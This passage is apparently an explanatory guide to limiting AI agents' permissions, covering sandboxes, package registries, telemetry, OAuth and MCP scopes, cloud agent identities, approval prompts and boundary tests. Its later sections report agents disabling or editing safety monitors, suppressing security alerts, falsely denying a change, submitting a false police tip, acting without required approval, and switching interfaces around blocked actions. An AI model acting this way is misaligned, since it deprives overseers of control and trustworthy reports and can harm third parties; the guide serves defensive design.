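Docker's stricter "Locked Down" setting blocks everything, even the model provider, until the user allows it, according to Docker's *Local policy*. If an organisation manages the sandboxes, its rules replace the developer's. Those rules block anything the organisation hasn't allowed, according to *Organization governance*. But *Manage cloud network policy* warns that neither the local rules nor the organisation's network policy carries over when a sandbox moves to Docker's cloud. A team that moves an agent there has to set its limits again.

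### Mirrors, fixed versions and waiting periods

An agent that can reach a public registry can download almost anything anyone has published there. A company can instead run its own registry, or a mirror that copies selected packages from the public one, and let the agent reach only that host.

According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), administrators can add an allowed host, such as an internal package registry, for every repository. They can also stop individual repositories from adding hosts. To make the internal registry the only source of packages, they would also have to turn off GitHub's recommended list, which includes the public registries.

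A mirror that automatically copies every new package also copies the malicious ones. A company that reviews packages before adding them gets more protection, but its developers have to wait for the review.

An easier measure is to fix package versions in a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package, including indirect dependencies. An installation that follows the lockfile won't pick up a compromised release published later. It won't pick up security fixes either, so someone has to update the versions from time to time. The agent can normally edit the lockfile, and a reviewer should treat a changed version as new, untrusted code.

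A waiting period reduces the risk of those updates by giving other people time to discover a malicious release, but it doesn't stop one that stays hidden for longer than the wait. Robert reports that since April 2026 pnpm has by default refused versions less than 24 hours old. npm has offered a delay since February but leaves it off by default.

Kits run their installation commands with root privileges inside the sandbox. Docker accepts kits only from registries on an allowlist, which by default contains only Docker Hub, Docker's own registry. Many publishers use Docker Hub, so the user still has to judge each kit.

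Developers also publish packages to the registry, so an agent with a publishing token could release private code or a harmful update. GitHub plans to reduce this risk around January 2027 by restricting npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication. These tokens will only be able to prepare a release, which a person must approve before it becomes public.

### What the agent's maker collects

"Telemetry" can mean usage data that a program sends to its maker, or records that an organisation keeps of its own agents. Each has its own settings.

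| Data sent to a maker or its supplier | Default | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's usage measurements | On with Anthropic's own service | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Claude Code's error reports, sent to the company Sentry | On with Anthropic's own service | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| Host names that Claude Code checks before fetching a page | On with every model provider | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |
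| Codex's anonymous usage measurements | On | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
| Usage data from gh, GitHub's command-line program | On | `GH_TELEMETRY=false` |

The usage measurements describe how the program performs, not what the developer is working on. Anthropic's *Data usage* says Claude Code's measurements contain no code or file paths. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says Codex's measurements can include the name of a tool the agent used, but not the command itself.

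Before Claude Code's web-fetching tool opens a page, it sends the page's host name to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. A company that calls Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud might not expect this, because usage measurements and error reports are normally off there. Claude Code's general switch for non-essential traffic doesn't affect the host-name check. The check can be turned off separately, but that removes a protection, so Anthropic recommends adding rules about which sites the tool may open.

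A data-collection setting in one program doesn't control the other programs an agent uses. For example, the setting in gh, GitHub's command-line tool, doesn't cover its extensions, which can include agents and may collect their own data, according to GitHub (2026).

None of these switches affects what the harness sends to the model. Users can also choose to send a maker far more than usage data. For example, Claude Code's feedback command uploads the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years.

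### What an organisation may want to record

After an agent deletes a file or contacts an unexpected host, a company needs to find out what the agent did. Claude Code and Codex can export activity logs to a collector the company runs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard, but this is off by default in both. OpenAI keeps such logs of its own coding agents to help explain their behaviour.

Turning on log export may not capture enough detail. By default, Claude Code's logs leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, including shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. A company using these defaults may learn that the agent ran a command but not which one. It can turn on those details, but commands and prompts may contain passwords or private data, so the system collecting the logs needs protection too. Codex's logs also hide prompt text by default but can include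 part of a tool's output.

Administrators can lock where Claude Code sends its logs, and the program then removes any conflicting destination a developer has set. A developer can still turn off a type of log unless the administrator locks that setting too. In Codex, a downloaded project can't change where the logs go, because Codex ignores that setting in project files.

### How one network rule can block both

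The harness sends both kinds of telemetry itself, so a rule that covers only the agent's commands affects neither. But if a company runs the whole harness in a container or virtual machine that can connect only to the model provider and the package registry, it blocks Claude Code's error reports to Sentry, as it may have wanted, and also the activity logs meant for its own collector. Claude Code records the failed exports in its debug log, which people may not check until after an incident.

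Rules that allow or block hosts can't always separate the monitoring data a company collects from the data an agent sends to its maker. If both use the same commercial monitoring service, blocking that service may stop both. Allowing the service lets the agent send data to any customer's account there, including an attacker's. Claude Code's default allowlist for cloud sessions includes several such services, among them Sentry, Datadog and Honeycomb.

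The host-name check poses a similar problem because it uses api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's model service. If a company blocks that address, Claude Code's web-fetching tool fails, and the company also loses access to the model if it gets it directly from Anthropic.

A company that wants to collect its own logs without sending usage data to the maker should therefore use the program's switches to stop sending that data and add its own collector to the allowlist. It should then start a session and check that the collector received a record of it.

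## How are an agent's permissions set in cloud services?

Suppose the developer wants an agent to find the customer's email about the broken menu. The messages are on the mail provider's servers, so which ones the agent may read depends on its credential for the mail service, not on the sandbox on the developer's computer.

An agent can get such a credential in two ways. With delegated access, a user lets the agent use some of the user's own permissions. Alternatively, the agent has its own identity in the service, and an administrator gives that identity permissions directly. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) provides for both. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app access their account.

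Delegation suits the email search because the agent works for one person on that person's data. An agent that checks the company's servers every night isn't working for a particular user, so it needs its own identity.

### How a user delegates access to mail

With Gmail, the delegation would go like this:

1. **Request.** The agent's app opens Google's sign-in page in the browser and names the scopes it wants. Here it asks only for `gmail.readonly`, which lets it view messages and settings.
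2. **Consent.** The developer signs in, and Google shows which app is asking and what it wants to do. The app doesn't receive the password.
3. **Token.** If the developer agrees, Google sends the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The app then checks which scopes it received.
4. **Use.** The agent sends the token with each request, and Google returns the customer's message. If the agent tries to send a reply, even because of an instruction hidden in that message, Google refuses because the token doesn't include a scope for sending.
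5. **Expiry.** The access token stops working, often after about an hour. The app may also have a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the developer again.
6. **Revocation.** The developer can withdraw the app's access in the account settings. Some services still accept an access token they have already issued until it expires.

Short-lived access tokens offer limited protection because an agent with a refresh token can get new ones. Microsoft describes refresh tokens as long-lived, and its consent page lists the permission to receive them as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". A user who approves an agent to handle one email may therefore give it access for months. Users are safer if they revoke the access when they no longer need the agent.

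A user also can't choose a narrower permission than the service offers. Google lists these scopes, among others:

| Scope | Read messages | Send messages | Delete permanently, bypassing the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Labels and headers only | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts | Yes | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | No |
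| Full mail access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send them, so a developer who wants to review each reply first has to rely on the harness to block sending. They also can't limit reading to one sender or folder, so the agent looking for one complaint can also open password-reset messages.

Google classifies permission to read a whole mailbox as "restricted", and permission to send mail as "sensitive", a less strict category. An app that stores restricted data on its servers has to pass a security assessment. The assessment gives users some assurance about the app's maker, but it doesn't check what an agent does with a particular message.

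### What the MCP specification requires

Many agents reach online services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026, revision of 28 July) sets out how a remote MCP server can use OAuth. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows an assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company file store it has never contacted before.

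1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The file store refuses it and points to a document that names the authorization servers it trusts. An authorization server is the system that signs users in and issues tokens.
2. The assistant opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and specifies that it wants a token for this file store.
3. The user signs in and consents. If the reply identifies its sender, the assistant checks that it came from the expected authorization server. It then collects the token.
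4. The file store checks that the token is meant for it and covers reading, then returns the presentation.
5. If the assistant later tries to delete a file, the file store refuses and names the scope it would need. The assistant can then request a broader token, and the authorization server may ask the user again.

| Matter | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | The maker decides | Optional |
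| Finding the authorization server | The MCP server names the ones it trusts | Required |
| Using a token on another server | Each MCP server rejects tokens meant for others | Required |
| Passing the agent's token on to another service | Forbidden | Required |
| Token lifetime | Short | Recommended |
| A missing permission | The MCP server names the scope it needs | Recommended |
| What each scope permits, and how users consent | The makers of the MCP server and the authorization server decide | Left open |

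The required rules apply only to makers who support this form of authorization. Local MCP servers that communicate with the harness through standard input and output shouldn't use it. They get their credentials from their environment instead, often through environment variables.

The ban on forwarding tokens addresses the confused deputy problem. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the file store's MCP server to get its own token for any separate storage service it uses. But the specification doesn't limit what that second token permits. If the token opens every employee's files, the server has to work out which ones this user may see, and a mistake could expose the rest.

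How well scopes limit an agent also depends on the server's maker. If a server doesn't name the scopes that a first request needs, the client (the part of the harness that talks to the server) should ask for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. If the maker of a mail server puts both reading and sending on the list, agents will ask for both.

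Permissions can also build up during a task. When a client needs a new scope, it also requests the earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. The assistant that had to delete one file may still be able to delete files when it goes back to reading. Dissanayaka adds that OAuth records consent only when the user grants access, but the agent may use that access hundreds of calls later for something the user didn't anticipate.

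Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision, including the check on who sent the authorization reply, but no fundamentally new concepts. Companies can therefore reuse much of their existing sign-in infrastructure.

MCP authorization covers only requests made through MCP. An agent with a read-only mail token could still send a message if it can also operate a browser where the developer is signed in to Gmail. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose applying one policy to an action's effect, such as sending a message to a certain person, whether the agent's route is a window, a command or an MCP server. In their design, an agent that switches routes needs a new authorization. Their reference system covers 60 routes. It protects only registered routes, so a company would have to update the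 list as it added tools.

### Roles and short-lived credentials

Cloud platforms usually give an identity its permissions through roles. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can assign for all of a company's resources or just one. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that needs to read one Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for secrets. The administrator can assign the agent a reader role on that vault alone.

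An agent also needs a way to prove its identity. Programs have often used key files that stay valid until someone replaces them. Google Cloud instead gives each agent a certificate that is valid for 24 hours, and renews it automatically. Developers can't create long-lived keys for agent identities.

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, defines this as a token that anyone who has it can use. Google ties an agent's access tokens for Google Cloud to the certificate, so a copied token doesn't work by itself. Chrome can tie a login session to one computer in a similar way.

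*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes exchanging a user's token for a narrower one. The new token identifies both the user and the agent, and works only at the service the agent needs. The user doesn't have to approve each service separately, which makes the administrator's settings more important.

An agent can use both kinds of access in one task. In an example from AWS, an agent runs filtered searches of company documents under its own role, but queries a database with temporary credentials limited to the current user. The database limit is stronger, because AWS enforces it even if the agent requests another user's records. The document search probably depends on the agent's software adding the right filter each time.

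### How the limits combine

When an agent acts for a user, it can do only what both the user and the agent may do. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the effective permission. An organisation can add a ceiling, which no other grant can exceed:

```
effective permission = what the user may do
                       AND what the user's grant to the agent covers
                       AND what the organisation's ceiling allows
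```

Suppose the developer also manages the company's user accounts, and the agent has a token for reading mail, reading files and changing accounts.

| Action | Developer's rights | Agent's token | Company's ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send mail as the developer | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read a colleague's private files | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
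| Reset a colleague's password | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

When an agent acts under its own identity, the cloud service checks only the agent's permissions, not those of the person using it. If an administrator has let a company agent read all personnel files, an intern could ask it about a manager's salary, and the service would return the file. The agent's own software would have to check whether the intern may see it. Microsoft therefore recommends using such company-wide permissions sparingly. When an agent answers questions for individual employees, delegation is usually safer because the service also checks the employee's permissions.

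An agent's own permissions are the sum of those it gets from its roles, its groups and any bundles of access that someone requested for it. So if an administrator removes a role, the agent may still have the same access through a group.

Organisations can cap an agent's permissions in several ways. In Microsoft's system, administrators can require their own approval for every app, or let employees approve only apps from verified publishers. Google Cloud's Principal Access Boundary limits the resources an agent can reach, regardless of its other permissions. Administrators can also write deny rules for particular agents or for all of them, as Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* explains.

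### Microsoft's and Google's agent identities

Microsoft Entra, which manages work accounts, and Google Cloud both offer identities made for agents. With either, an agent can use access delegated by a user or act under its own authority.

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Google Cloud Agent Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Belong to a blueprint that many agents can share | A separate certificate for each agent |
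| Powerful roles | Microsoft blocks some for all agents | The company mostly sets its own limits |
| After an agent's deletion | Microsoft says no permission assignments remain | Inactive permissions remain until someone removes them |
| Activity logs | Some don't distinguish agents from apps or people | Show both identities when an agent acts for a user |

An Entra blueprint is a template that a company uses to create agent identities. Administrators can grant a permission to the blueprint once, and all its agents inherit it. This is convenient because, as Microsoft points out, an automated workflow may create and remove agents thousands of times a day. But the blueprint holds the credentials for all of them, so Compass Security (2026) warns that anyone who steals those credentials may be able to affect every agent made from the blueprint. Companies should therefore avoid putting agents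 with very different permissions under one blueprint.

Microsoft doesn't let anyone, including administrators, make an agent a Global Administrator or a User Administrator. It also blocks agents from getting permission to change every user account through Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's cloud data. Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged and gives a reader role as an example, but its list of permitted roles also includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, which manage a company's mail, files and chat. The restrictions make it harder for an agent to take over the company's accounts, but an administrator can still give an agent enough power to do serious damage.

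Google lists only some old storage roles as unavailable to agents. Microsoft's approach better protects a company that sets no limits of its own. Google's boundary is more useful to a company that knows which resources an agent needs, because the boundary can exclude all others.

The permissions a replaced agent leaves behind in Google's cloud are mostly a nuisance. The new agent doesn't inherit them, because it gets a new identifier even if it has the same name and code. The gap in Microsoft's logs matters more after an incident. Microsoft says its Graph activity logs record an agent as an application, or as a user if it has a user account, so investigators have to compare them with the sign-in logs to tell which entries came from agents.

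Some systems accept only user accounts, so Entra can pair an agent with one, and the agent doesn't need to use an employee's account. The paired account has its own ID and a label that marks it as an AI agent's.

### What a disposable cloud computer isolates

Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft (2026) made generally available in June, gives an agent a temporary Windows desktop in Microsoft's cloud. A company prepares a pool of these Cloud PCs. An agent checks one out for a task, signs in with its own Entra user account, and returns it afterwards. Microsoft resets the machine before another agent uses it. According to Microsoft, a person can watch the session and take control.

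Running the agent in a cloud environment keeps it away from the files, browser sessions and stored passwords on an employee's computer. Resetting that environment between sessions removes files and programs that the agent leaves behind, so a malicious download in one session shouldn't affect the next.

Microsoft leaves control over what an agent may do in other services to the policies of those services, not to the Cloud PC. For example, an agent on a Cloud PC might have a token that can delete any file in the company's SharePoint. If the agent follows a planted instruction to delete the customer records, SharePoint deletes them because the token is valid, and resetting the Cloud PC afterwards doesn't restore them.

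Companies can also use Conditional Access, a set of sign-in rules, to block agents on Cloud PCs that don't meet their security requirements. This helps if someone has tampered with the machine, but a misled agent on a machine that meets them would still pass the check.

A reset also doesn't cancel a bearer token that the agent has already leaked. A bound token like Google's would reduce that risk, but the agent could still misuse it from inside the Cloud PC. A read-only token on the developer's own computer would protect the customer's mailbox better than a full-access token on a fresh Cloud PC, provided the agent had no other way into the account.

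## What can still go wrong when the permissions are enforced?

Even if every limit described so far works, the agent can still do harm with the access it has left. The sandbox can confine its commands, the proxy can hide the GitHub token, and Gmail can reject requests the mail token doesn't cover, but the user may have approved more access than the task needed. The agent may also use a permitted action for something nobody asked for, or get a forbidden result through an interface that nobody restricted.

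### People share too much, and sometimes too little

Consent prompts protect users only if users refuse the right requests. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how well people do this when an agent asks for personal data. They asked 205 US adults, recruited through Prolific, a service that finds paid research participants, to train an imaginary personal assistant.

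Each participant answered 20 questions about passing data to tools, in areas from entertainment to finance. For each item of data, they could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much.

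Almost all participants (95.1%) gave the assistant standing permission by choosing "always share" at least once. On average they chose it for about a third of the data, ranging from 22.2% in finance to 55.6% in entertainment.

Nine in ten participants shared unneeded data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and only 3% never did. They shared about 78% of the unneeded items they wrongly believed were necessary, and still shared nearly 38% of those they correctly judged unnecessary.

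The same people also withheld data that a task needed, and only 8.9% never did. They held back a Social Security number in about 46% of cases, passport information in 54% and a child's name in 65%. Wu and colleagues think many of these refusals were deliberate, since people who withheld sensitive data often reported privacy concerns in the same area. Participants were much less careful with data that sounded harmless, oversharing the name of an office chat workspace in 88.9% of cases.

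Participants seemed to become more cautious when the assistant asked for unneeded data. The share who chose "never share" at least once was 68% on the ordinary questions and 78.8% on those with unneeded data. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. This fall is weak evidence, because only five questions included unneeded data, so participants had fewer chances to choose any given answer. The increase in "never share" is more convincing because it happened despite those fewer chances.

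The data was imaginary, and the researchers decided what each task needed. They also asked participants about privacy beforehand to make them more careful, so people doing real work may well share more.

### Why users stop reading prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users of coding agents who turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. The paper examines 290 reports of agents' file problems, and problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little. A few reports involved both.

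A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Products use more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, mostly for file edits.

Approval fatigue is a user's gradual loss of attention to approval prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A harness therefore shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as proof of trust, because the user may have been tired or busy.

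The same problem affects a remedy that Wu and colleagues built and tested, a model that predicts a user's sharing decisions from earlier ones and from those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time, but would have shared 15.2% of the data that users wanted to withhold. When it made only its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only about a quarter of the requests. Accuracy was measured against the user's own choices, so a model trained on someone who overshares will learn to overshare.

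Sandboxes reduce the number of prompts, if their makers' figures are reliable, and Apple's new warnings make some prompts harder to ignore. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. The developer can easily reverse a committed change to the website's code, but can't take back an email to a customer. Users with limited patience for prompts should focus on those for actions like the email.

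### How agents ask for permission

Users can set their own rules for an agent instead of approving every action separately. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for doing this and divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Main options, from least to most user control |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user states a rule | No way to state one; ordinary language; privacy labels on data; fixed choices such as "allow" or "deny"; structured rules; a program the user writes |
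| Derivation | The system turns it into a rule it can apply | A model guesses the rule from the request; a model translates the user's words; ordinary code translates them; the system uses the rule exactly as written |
| Enforcement | The system applies the rule to an action | The model's own compliance; checks by outside tools; a second model's judgement; code that a model writes; ordinary code; the user's decision each time |

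Suppose the developer writes, "Don't email customers without asking me." A model might translate this into a rule about the function that sends new messages, and ordinary code would then block that function until the developer agreed. If the rule left out the separate function for replying, the code would enforce the rule exactly as written, and the agent could still reply to customers without asking.

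Twelve of the 21 systems were designed to reduce the user's effort, and eleven used formal methods to define their rules precisely. Twelve enforced their rules deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same decision. No system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

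| Agent | What the user could control | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
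| Claude Cowork | Access to folders | Old sessions kept their access, and users couldn't withdraw it in the app |
| Codex | Approval of actions, or an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer was off by default, but once on it applied to every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling, because a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect Claude to wait. Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. A model's account of its own software is weak evidence, as the Muse dispute showed, but the browser's log also listed the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little damage, but the setting sometimes doesn't apply, so it is a poor basis for deciding what else to connect.

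These products change quickly, and their makers may have fixed some of the problems since. Michael and Roesner complain more broadly that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that they can't inspect or control. Such reviewers make mistakes too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems failed to catch some actions that exceeded the user's request when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

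### Permitted actions with the wrong purpose

Careful approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what the user wanted. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within their permissions but do more than they were asked. For example, an agent allowed to edit the website's files could repair the menu as asked and then rewrite the price list.

OpenAI described two more serious examples on 20 October 2026. In the first, an agent was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It took this to cover automatic security alerts too and suppressed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. In the second, an agent moving a program removed its safety monitor to match the version it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled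 their own monitoring* (2026) reported.

OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Neither news report mentions an agent breaking through an access limit. The ability to change code and settings, which coding agents need for ordinary work, may have been enough to weaken the safeguards.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation. It is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so, and says it is making monitoring harder for them to disable. Whatever the motive, a monitor that the agent can edit isn't a reliable check, so the monitor should run somewhere the agent can't change.

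In one case from Anthropic's 9 October report on actions on real websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that the model was told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but was not explicitly forbidden to submit forms. Anthropic thinks the model was inventing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

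In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An explicit ban on submitting forms might have prevented the false tip, but in this case the model already had a rule and misjudged which click was final. To prevent that mistake, software outside the model would have to recognise the submission and block it.

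Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. In some cases, Claude exploited basic flaws in a website's software rather than misusing access it had been granted, so the site's own protection failed as well. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That limit is sensible for tests, which can use practice copies of websites, but it wouldn't work for an agent that has to answer a real customer.

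### Reaching the same effect by another interface

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when they are refused permission. This is often useful. If the sandbox blocks a download, for example, the agent may find that the project already contains a suitable library. But a workaround may also lead to what the user wanted to prevent.

Suppose the developer keeps the shop's customer orders in a folder and adds a harness rule that blocks any command to delete them. An agent that also controls the desktop could have its command blocked and still use the file manager to move the folder to the bin, like the tax return in the earlier example.

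The policy on effects that Zhu and Wang propose would cover both the command and the click. Their protocol would handle the order folder like this:

1. **Translate.** Software turns the click or command into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, what they want to do and which folder it concerns.
2. **Check.** The system compares that effect with the policy. It also considers earlier actions, in case the new one would complete a forbidden combination.
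3. **Issue a ticket.** If the policy allows the deletion, the agent gets a ticket for this one action, through this one interface, on the folder in its present state.
4. **Check again.** Just before the deletion, the system repeats the checks. It refuses if the ticket has expired, the folder has changed or the agent has switched interfaces.
5. **Confirm.** The storage system returns a receipt. If the receipt is missing, the system reports that the result is uncertain, because the deletion may have happened anyway.

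The agent needs a new ticket when it switches interfaces because their default settings can differ. For instance, a file manager normally moves a deleted folder to the bin, while a command may delete it permanently.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 1,732 artificial scenarios. These covered 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access, carried out through five kinds of interface: graphical windows, commands, direct requests to a service, scripts and MCP tools.

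| What the system checks | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The policy, on one interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
| The same policy on effects, across all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| Everything in the full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

Guarding one interface scored low largely because of the test's design. The 576 correct decisions equal the 480 scenarios with a straightforward permitted action plus the 96 in which a forbidden action came through the guarded interface.

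The shared policy failed in 292 scenarios. In 96 of them the agent switched interfaces after approval, and in another 96 something relevant changed between approval and action. The other 100 involved combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document through one interface and sending it to an outsider through another. A policy that checks each action separately may allow both steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the same problem for human reviewers with an approval screen that links a request to earlier steps and shows their combined consequence.

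Zhu and Wang used their own rules to determine the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that their software follows those rules. No agent took part, so the test doesn't measure how often real agents switch interfaces or how well the protocol would stop them. Zhu and Wang haven't published the software or the scenarios, so others can't repeat the test. The comparison still shows which kinds of mistake a simpler check would miss.

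### What the remedies cost

**Permissions for one task** are the most direct answer to excessive approval. The developer could let the agent edit the menu's files today and withdraw access tonight. The service in Hossen's tests similarly rejected every approval that the user's task hadn't authorised.

Someone still has to work out what the task needs. Five of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed let a model predict the policy from the user's request or other context. This saves effort, but a vague request may produce a loose policy. A narrow task also would not have protected the monitor that OpenAI's second agent removed, because the agent's task was to move the program that contained the monitor.

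**Checks at the moment of action** can catch what an earlier approval overlooked. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes an open-source program of the same name that compares each tool call with a written policy and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Aravind tested the program with 14 actions, including reading an SSH key and deleting a database table, and it made the intended decision on 13. It blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user, because a rule against deleting the whole disk also matched the start of the folder's path.

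Each decision took less than a millisecond, so speed is no reason to leave such checks out. There is much less evidence that they make agents safer, because Aravind chose the actions and sent them directly to AgentWall instead of using an agent, which might have tried the same thing in different words. Like a harness rule, AgentWall needs a sandbox to restrict whatever an allowed command starts.

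A check at the moment of action also has to identify what needs protecting. It can easily detect an attempt to read an SSH key, because the key's location is known in advance. It would have more trouble detecting that a few deleted lines of code were a safety monitor, unless someone had marked them as protected.

**Rules on the effect** work best for agents that switch between interfaces, but they take the most work to set up. Someone has to keep the list of routes up to date and write a translator for each one. Zhu and Wang don't try to work out the effects of arbitrary shell programs. They recommend replacing open-ended shell access with a limited set of commands, or leaving it outside the protected system. That would exclude much of what a coding agent does. The approach is better suited to a company's payment system, which has fewer kinds of action and where a mistake may cost enough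 to justify the work.

Restricting access to the order folder itself takes the developer less work than blocking each way the agent could delete it. If the folder belongs to another account and the developer's account can only read it, the kernel refuses the deletion whether the agent types a command or clicks in the file manager. The developer then has to switch accounts to change an order by hand. A backup that the agent can't reach would also help with mistakes that no rule anticipated, though it can't undo sending an email.

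## How can the boundaries be checked before an agent is given access?

Before relying on a read-only order folder, the developer can put a dummy file in it and try to delete the file using the agent's account. The test takes a minute and can catch a mistake that someone reading the settings would miss.

### A written policy, a loaded policy and a tested boundary

To check that a boundary works, someone has to try a forbidden action by the route the agent would use and see whether it fails. A written policy records what its author wanted to allow, but it may not block the action even if the harness or operating system has loaded it and started without an error.

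Software can accept a policy and then apply less of it than the author expected. In the MXC preview, a line forbidding outgoing connections loaded on Windows and had no effect. Claude Code also has valid settings that may not do what a user expects, according to Anthropic:

- **Paths.** In a list of readable folders, a full stop means the project if the list is in the project's settings file. In the user's own settings file, it means the folder where Claude Code keeps its settings.
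- **Location.** The setting that refuses unlisted hosts without asking has no effect in a project's settings file.
- **Wildcards.** A rule for `example.*` applies to the web-fetching tool but not to sandboxed commands.
- **Patterns.** Claude Code can hide the part of a credential file that matches a pattern. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file.

The Config tab of Claude Code's sandbox panel shows the combined settings from all the program's configuration files. A developer can spot a misplaced path there, but the tab shows only the loaded policy.

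### Checking a small task

In this example, the developer wants Claude Code to edit the website's project on a Mac and install one npm package, the menu library.

1. **List what the task needs.** The agent has to read and change the project folder, run npm and connect to npm's registry. It doesn't need mail, SSH keys or any other host.
2. **List what the account already reaches.** From the account and terminal the agent will use, the developer looks for readable folders, including cloud storage and other users' home folders. The list should also cover tokens in environment variables, the terminal's TCC permissions and background services such as Docker.
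3. **Apply the policy.** The developer writes rules that allow what is on the first list and block as much of the rest as possible.
4. **Test permitted and forbidden actions.** The agent tries the edit and the installation, then a few harmless actions that should fail.
5. **Record the result.** The record needs the date, the versions of macOS and Claude Code, a copy of the settings, and the exact output of each test.
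6. **Repeat after updates.** The developer runs the same tests after an update to the system or harness, and after any change to the settings.

For the third step, the project's settings file could contain:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "network": {
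      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

The file rules come from an example in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. They block reading anywhere in the home folder except the project. The two settings after `enabled` stop Claude Code from running commands outside the sandbox when the sandbox can't start or after a command has failed inside it.

The first installation will probably fail because npm normally keeps its cache in a hidden folder in the home folder. The developer could give the agent access to that folder, or could have npm keep its cache inside the project for this task without changing the boundary. Either way, the developer should rerun all the tests, because a change for one tool can affect other commands.

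### Harmless probes

A probe is a small action that shows whether a boundary holds and does no damage if it doesn't.

| Probe | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Change a file in the project | The change succeeds | The policy is too strict for the task |
| Install the package | The installation succeeds | The policy leaves out a host or folder that npm needs |
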